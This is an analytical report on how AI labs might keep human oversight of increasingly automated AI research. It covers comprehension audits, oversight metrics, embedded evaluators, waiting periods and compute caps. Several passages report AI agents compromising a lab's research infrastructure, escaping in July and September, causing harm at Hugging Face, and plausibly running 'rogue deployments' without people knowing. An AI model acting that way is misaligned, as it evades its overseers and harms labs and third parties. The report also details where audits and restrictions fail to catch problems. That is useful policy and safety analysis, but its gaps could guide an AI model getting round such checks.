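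None of these events shows that automation has reduced staff leverage. Coxon and Robinson gave other reasons for leaving, OpenAI gave a different reason for the dismissals, and companies fired people long before they had AI agents. The letter could even be a sign of staff leverage, since over a thousand employees apparently felt secure enough to sign it. Better evidence would be whether labs replace people who leave, how much departures delay projects, and whether labs make concessions to keep staff.

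The metrics that Chan and colleagues propose include the number of researchers a lab employs and the share of its research spending that goes on capital, such as computing power, instead of people. If a lab's output kept growing while the number of researchers fell and the capital share rose, that would suggest the lab needed its staff less.

### What happened when OpenAI restricted a model

Even when overseers persuade a lab to restrict a model, researchers still want results and will look for other ways to get them. OpenAI published unusually detailed figures on this.

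On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models for about two weeks. Some experiments on Astra, a model it had not yet released, continued, but most of their computing power went to runs meant to test the new safety and security measures.

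On August 7, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities under OpenAI's safety framework. The company then required researchers to run the model in more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

These percentages imply that Astra-class models' share of the computing power in these workloads fell from about a quarter to about a tenth. The total computing power used fell by only about 2%. OpenAI writes that the pattern is consistent with researchers switching to other models, and that colleagues reported finding other uses for the computing power. The data covers only one week and the reinforcement-learning workloads that OpenAI analysed. Some of the increase in other work might have happened anyway.

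If OpenAI wanted to keep a possibly dangerous model in a secure environment, it is no problem that researchers used that model less and presumably safer ones more. The small effect on total computing power may also make labs more willing to impose such restrictions, because researchers can keep working. But if a restriction is meant to slow research so that overseers can catch up, this one would have achieved very little. Overseers would have had almost as many experiments to check as before, plus new security rules to enforce.

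OpenAI similarly suggests that discussions about pacing AI should consider what happens to the computing power that a restriction frees. A restriction also frees researchers. A lab that stops them from working on one model should expect them to work on another, unless it gives them a reason to do something else, such as reviewing.

### Reasons for a lab to check carefully

Labs also have selfish reasons to oversee their research well, and the most dependable is probably that bad research wastes money. A lab that trains a large model on the basis of a faulty experiment may lose months of work. Labs can also lose work when agents escape. OpenAI lost two weeks of training on its most important models because of the July incidents, and Gioino reports that it paused training again in September after another escape. Losses like these might well change the mind of a manager who thought careful monitoring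 was a waste of time.

Labs have less incentive to catch errors in safety research than in other AI research. If a faulty evaluation makes a model look safer than it is, the lab still launches the model on time.

Reputation works better against failures that the public can see. Axios reports that Coxon's resignation post had over 115 million views, and both labs have to recruit from a small group of people, many of whom worry about safety. The desire for a good reputation may also explain some of the labs' openness. Anthropic gave METR more access than required by any law that METR's reviews mention, and Mowshowitz praised the company for allowing the investigation while criticising the redactions. But a lab can protect its reputation equally well by preventing a failure or by keeping it secret, so reputation encourages good oversight only if outsiders can find out about failures.

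Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public gives it another reason to be candid, because investors in the United States can sue if the documents for such a sale mislead them about something important. A vague sentence in a risk report carries less legal risk. This may help explain why Anthropic discussed the automation threshold so prominently in its filings. However, investors may also welcome news that a company's research is speeding up, so the filings don't prove that the threat of lawsuits made Anthropic disclose something it would rather have hidden.

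Labs could also become liable for harm their agents cause others. If OpenAI had to pay for all the harm from incidents like the one at Hugging Face, *L* in the earlier formula would include that harm, and more checks would be worth their cost. Liability works less well for a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage.

Regulation can address the risk that a careful lab may fall behind a careless one. OpenAI writes that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards self-improvement. It plans to publish such data anyway, but if every lab had to, none would fall behind by being open. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported in September that companies were discussing auditing one another, and in October that six of them had signed an accord with the White House. Competitors would be well qualified to audit one another and would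 have good reason to find faults, although a lab that expects an audit in return might be lenient.

Rules based on a lab's own promises, such as the audit requirement coming in Illinois, give the lab a good reason to keep its promises but also a reason to promise less.

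## Proposals to keep people able to oversee the research

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of research would have to explain it to an independent examiner without AI help. If they couldn't, the lab would have to pause the work. Labs' promises so far cover what their models can do and how they will safeguard them. As far as Bodkin and colleagues know, no lab has promised to stop if its staff no longer understand the research.

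Some industries already examine people as well as products. In the United States, nuclear reactor operators need a licence. But engineers understand the principles of a reactor far better than anyone understands a large AI model, so an examiner in an AI lab has to decide how much it is fair to ask of staff.

### How a comprehension audit works

An audit covers one "contribution", a piece of work that changes the lab's products or beliefs, such as a new training recipe or an experiment and its conclusion. A contribution may include hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results has to answer for all of it, however much of it AI did.

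The auditors need expert knowledge of the subject. They begin with the kind of introduction a new employee gets, and then follow the lab's experiments, code changes and coming releases. They pick some contributions to audit at random, and others because the work is important or because nobody seems to have looked at it closely, for instance when the records show that staff never questioned what an agent produced.

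The auditors read the code, the results and the history of decisions before telling the team anything. If the records already show close human involvement and the auditors didn't choose the contribution at random, they can write a short screening report and skip the meeting. Otherwise they notify the team and schedule a meeting soon enough that nobody has time to learn what they should already know. Bodkin and colleagues don't specify how many days that is. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the lab has to treat the work as failed until the meeting takes place.

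The meeting is like a thesis defence and might last 90 minutes. Staff can use AI to find and display a file, but not to analyse it or answer questions. They also have to say when an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the work. Nobody has to know everything, as long as someone on the team can answer each important question.

The team needs a thorough understanding of the design, the code and the reasons for its decisions, but good familiarity with the results and their analysis is enough. For example, if an agent had left crashed training runs out of a comparison, the auditors could fairly ask the team what happened to those runs. The team doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does beyond what the field knows.

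Teams receive one of three grades. A team passes if it shows adequate understanding throughout. It gets a conditional pass if it has a gap in a less critical area, and its manager then has a deadline for fixing it. A team fails if it has even one critical gap. The lab must then pause development of the contribution and any release that depends on it, including releases for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything, and the lab has to withdraw the affected releases.

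The team sees a draft of the report and can ask for corrections. If it still disagrees, it can appeal to a review board. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, because a second meeting would give the team more time to study. The pause continues during the appeal, because otherwise a lab could protect its launch dates by appealing every failure.

A team can pass even if it is wrong about the science, because the grading rules address errors of scientific judgement through recommendations and don't count them as failures of comprehension. In one of two fictional cases in the paper, a team that took a shortcut under deadline pressure passes because it understands what it put off.

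Audits therefore test how well staff understand the work, which is one part of oversight capacity. They may also lead people to check more carefully, since a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues found that people who felt accountable for their decisions relied less on automation. Audits don't give staff more time for review, but a lab that actually paused after each failed audit would have to limit its output to what its staff could explain, which would reduce the demand for oversight.

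### How many audits a lab needs

No lab could audit everything, so the auditors have to take a sample. Suppose a fraction *f* of all contributions would fail. A contribution chosen at random then passes with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* of them all pass with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. For that chance to reach a target *d*, the number of audits has to be at least

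*n* = ln(1 − *d*) / ln(1 − *f*).

If one contribution in ten would fail an audit, the lab needs 22 audits to have a 90% chance of finding a failure.

| Contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These are small numbers for a large lab, but finding one failure is much easier than finding them all. If a lab completes 500 contributions in a quarter and 50 of them would fail, 22 random audits will find about two. The other 48 will go ahead unless those two prompt a wider search. Bodkin and colleagues designed the audits to detect a general loss of understanding, which random sampling does well, but it is a poor way to find the most important contribution that nobody understands.

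The formula also assumes that the auditors recognise every failure. If they catch only half, they find failures in 5% of audits instead of 10%, and the lab needs 45 audits instead of 22. A clean record is also weak reassurance, because even if all 22 audits end in a pass and the auditors never miss a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 13% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

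The paper proposes a pilot of at least 22 audits. Two outside auditors would spend two weeks learning about the lab and then do about two audits a week, so the pilot would last about three months. It would take roughly 1,000 hours from the auditors and 150 from staff, not counting the lab's work to onboard the auditors and give them access. At $150 an hour, that comes to about $170,000, which a lab could easily afford. When the paper appeared in October 2026, no lab had run such a pilot.

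The pilot would show whether two auditors who grade separately agree at least 90% of the time and whether the lab can arrange meetings at short notice, without obliging the lab to pause anything. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that it could not show whether a lack of failures meant that staff understood their work or that the audit was bad at finding gaps. One possible remedy is to also audit some people who never worked on the contribution and have only read an AI's summary of it. If they passed too, the audit would be a poor test of understanding.

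### Would the audits work?

Staff might cram for the audit, although short notice and unpredictable follow-up questions make this harder. In the paper's other fictional case, a team answers the questions about architecture well and then fails on a follow-up. However, an AI model could probably write staff an excellent briefing overnight. The auditors also look for documents that show what people understood at the time, but agents may have written those documents. A team that crams successfully at least understands its own work afterward. The greater harm is that the lab would wrongly conclude from the sample that people also understood the hundreds of contributions that nobody examined.

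Junior staff could also be blamed for systems they had no real chance of understanding. To prevent this, Bodkin and colleagues want labs to keep audit results out of performance reviews and to make a manager or executive responsible for fixing each failure. Blame would still be hard to avoid entirely, since a failure could delay a launch and everyone in the meeting would know whose answers fell short. It would also be unfair to fail a team for not reading the code when it could meet its target only by not reading it, so an audit system would need a way to lower such targets.

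Auditors also have conflicts of interest. Managers may pressure internal auditors before a release, and external auditors may depend on the lab for money or continued access. METR has acknowledged that it could lose access to companies for criticising redactions, and a failing grade that stops a launch would be much less welcome than such criticism. Bodkin and colleagues think the strongest protection is a legal requirement for external audits in which the lab can't choose its auditor. Even then, there are so few leading labs that an auditor who upset one would have few other clients.

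The most basic objection is that people may not need to understand the work if automated checks are better at finding faults. Bodkin and colleagues reply that AI review can't replace human understanding until somebody shows that such review is adequate. They point out that even Recursive, a start-up that wants AI to improve itself, acknowledges that doing so safely is an unsolved research problem.

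This reply is convincing for decisions about whether to trust the models, because AI reviewers can miss the same problems as the agents they check, and somebody has to understand the monitoring systems' own code. It is less convincing for routine work with reliable tests, where 45 hours of an auditor's time per contribution might do more good elsewhere. No evidence yet shows that teams that pass an audit produce fewer serious errors than teams that fail, and the planned pilot wouldn't measure this. A lab could find out by following both groups' work for a year, but only if it kept good records of defects.

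### Metrics for oversight staff

Such records are among the fourteen metrics that Chan and colleagues propose. Five of the fourteen bear most directly on how staff oversee research.

| Metric | How a lab would collect it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Software sorts the activity on their screens into categories, such as writing code or reviewing AI output | An hour of skimming looks the same as an hour of careful reading |
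| Researcher headcount | Personnel records, split by team and seniority | It may stay high until automation is almost complete, because the remaining human tasks become more valuable |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | A survey at each major decision, such as whether to start a large training run | Staff may understate how much they relied on AI |
| Permission lists | A list of what agents may do, and what level of human approval each action needs | The approval may be a formality |
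| Retrospectives on defects | Staff trace faults in a sample of AI-generated work and record who had reviewed it | It includes only the faults that somebody eventually finds |

The retrospectives come closest to measuring the oversight gap itself. A lab would take a random sample of code changes, data analyses and logs from training runs. For each one, it would record whether a person had reviewed it, how much AI had helped with the review, how serious any defects were and how long they took to be found.

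If people review the riskiest changes, comparing defect rates could make human review look less effective than it is. A lab might find defects in 3% of reviewed changes and 2% of unreviewed ones, even though the reviews had prevented many more. To measure the effect of human review, the lab could choose some changes at random for people to review and compare them with similar changes that only an AI had checked.

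Retrospectives would also take the most effort. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies start with time allocation, high-stakes decisions and permission lists. However, they rate the survey of high-stakes decisions as only low to moderate in feasibility, because a lab would first have to agree on which decisions count as high-stakes. The time-tracking software also raises privacy concerns.

Bodkin and colleagues' review of what Anthropic and OpenAI publish lists none of the five. The labs do publish some related figures. OpenAI reports how often people intervene in agents' work, and Anthropic reports how much of its research AI leads. Anthropic also ran a partial retrospective by testing its code reviewer on past incidents, but this measured what Claude would have caught, not how well people had reviewed the code. Neither company has said what value of any of its metrics would make it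 slow down.

Some of these figures are sensitive. A list of what agents may do without approval could help an attacker, and a survey of high-stakes decisions could reveal a lab's strategy. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing such data only with auditors or government officials. This is practical. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic let METR see internal headcount data in the autumn.

Headcount measures oversight capacity, while time records and retrospectives reveal more about the oversight staff achieve. Permission lists roughly indicate how much oversight is needed. Measuring the gap between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved doesn't close it, though, and most of these metrics show a problem only after it has begun. To avoid government intervention, companies could also understate how much they have automated, so someone outside the lab needs to check the numbers.

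### Embedded evaluators

In its September article on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said it would embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor the company's published metrics. OpenAI also committed to employee-like access that month. Anthropic's chief executive wants the law to require such access. This is the third of five principles that *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) draws from his proposals for legislation.

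METR staff have worked inside Anthropic since October, and OpenAI began its narrower pilot with four organisations in November. METR's earlier assessments give some idea of what evaluators can learn this way. Between March and June 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. A single company's risk report could not have compared its rivals' internal models.

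For the autumn assessment, Anthropic went further and shared data on each stage of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to a METR statement that Mowshowitz quotes. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR still did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what Anthropic's redactions removed.

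Embedded evaluators mostly make it harder for a lab to hide an oversight gap. They do little of the checking themselves, so they can report that a team is short of review time but can't make up the shortfall. The commitments from Anthropic and OpenAI also don't include testing whether staff understand their research, although evaluators with this much access would be well placed to run comprehension audits.

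That would need more evaluators, and outside organisations already have trouble hiring. Two auditors working at the pilot's pace could complete about 26 audits a quarter, enough for a 90% chance of detecting a 10% failure rate across a whole lab. But a lab-wide sample might include only two or three contributions from any one team. For the same chance in each of ten teams, a lab would need 220 audits. Doing them all in one quarter would take about 17 auditors per lab, or 68 at four labs, nearly twice as many people as METR employed in August. If the labs spread the audits over a year, about 17 auditors could cover all four. The shortage therefore affects how quickly outsiders could notice a problem more than whether they could notice it.

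Outsiders may also come to understand less as they use more AI. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic gave METR free access to models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Such a small team probably could not have gotten through the material in eleven weeks without AI, but evaluators, like lab staff, then have to judge how far to trust an AI's reading of the evidence. The rules for comprehension audits let auditors use AI to prepare but require them to understand the work well enough to justify their own opinions, and a review board looks for signs that they rely on AI too much.

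Evaluators also get little practice at training the largest models, because only labs can afford to train them. Hiring people who have recently left a lab would help, although they might have to judge former colleagues' work.

### Waiting before using a new model

All of these proposals would be easier to carry out if research slowed down. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed that a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for its own AI research. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait, according to *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

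A waiting period gives evaluators time to test a model before it starts writing the code for its successor. An evaluator who needed three weeks to investigate an ambiguous result could finish during a 60-day wait but not a 14-day one. The wait also eases some of the pressure from release dates, because nobody has to ask for time to do the testing.

However, the wait does not reduce the work that already needs checking. The previous model's agents can keep running during the wait, so a team that is short of review time stays short. The wait only delays the larger shortage that a better model will cause.

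Waiting before using a new AI model may not slow research much either. Gould and Bostock tested such waits in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not provide that much time.

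Suppose better models double the pace of research every year. A lab that waits 60 days before using each new model then works at 2^(−60/365), or 89%, of the pace it would otherwise reach. With a 14-day wait, it works at 97%. If the pace doubled every four months, a 60-day wait would reduce it to about 71%. The wait slows research more when progress is faster, which fits Amodei's description of it as "a control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction from running away.

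Gould and Bostock measured the delay to superintelligence, but other benefits also matter to overseers. A guaranteed two months with each new model could help an evaluation team more than four extra months at the end. But this depends on what the lab does with the time. When OpenAI restricted one of its models in August, computing power moved to other models and the total hardly fell. A lab could likewise spend the 60 days producing more code with its old model.

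### Limits on computing power

A limit on computing power would be harder to get around by switching models. According to a summary by Bodkin and colleagues, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project proposed in August 2026 to cap the computing power that companies use for capabilities research and to require them to wait before using a new model in AI research.

A cap on computing power would directly reduce the demand for oversight, but less than proportionally. Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb, halving computing power would slow research by about 27%. Reviewers would probably have less code to read if the cap included the computing power that runs coding agents. If it covered only training and experiments, agents could write as much code as before, and researchers with fewer experiments to run might ask them for more.

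A regulator would also have to decide which work counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield found that boundary too fuzzy to draw exactly. If safety work were exempt, a lab could use the spare computing power to run more automated reviewers. That would help if the reviewers were good, but staff wouldn't understand the research any better.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's plan a step in the right direction but thinks it falls well short. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the United States' lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

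Much of this disagreement is about how long it will take to learn to make advanced AI safe. A narrower question is how much time oversight staff would need. A slowdown of a few months might be enough to build better review tools or reread the most important code. But if training a good reviewer takes years, labs would need a much longer slowdown to make up a shortage of reviewers.

A slowdown also leaves open what researchers should do instead. IFP, a think tank, proposes deciding in advance which kinds of automated research would pose severe risks, and setting a threshold for each. A lab that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as developing new applications of AI. This addresses the problem of restricted researchers finding another way to speed up research. But someone has to judge when a lab has crossed a threshold, and labs currently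 make most of those judgements themselves.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs adopt common limits on how capable their models may become, and cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the idea and gives Anthropic's response.

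The limits would depend partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, with a lower loss meaning a better model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code, so a lab might make a model much better at AI research without crossing the limit.

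Pachocki's proposal has an advantage over a fixed wait, because a lab that fell behind on oversight would have to stop until it caught up, however long that took. The milestones are difficult to choose, because a lab might become good at monitoring its models' behaviour while its staff understood less and less of the research that produced them. To prevent that, the milestones would have to include a test of the staff as well as the models. Comprehension audits could serve as that test if a pilot shows that they work.
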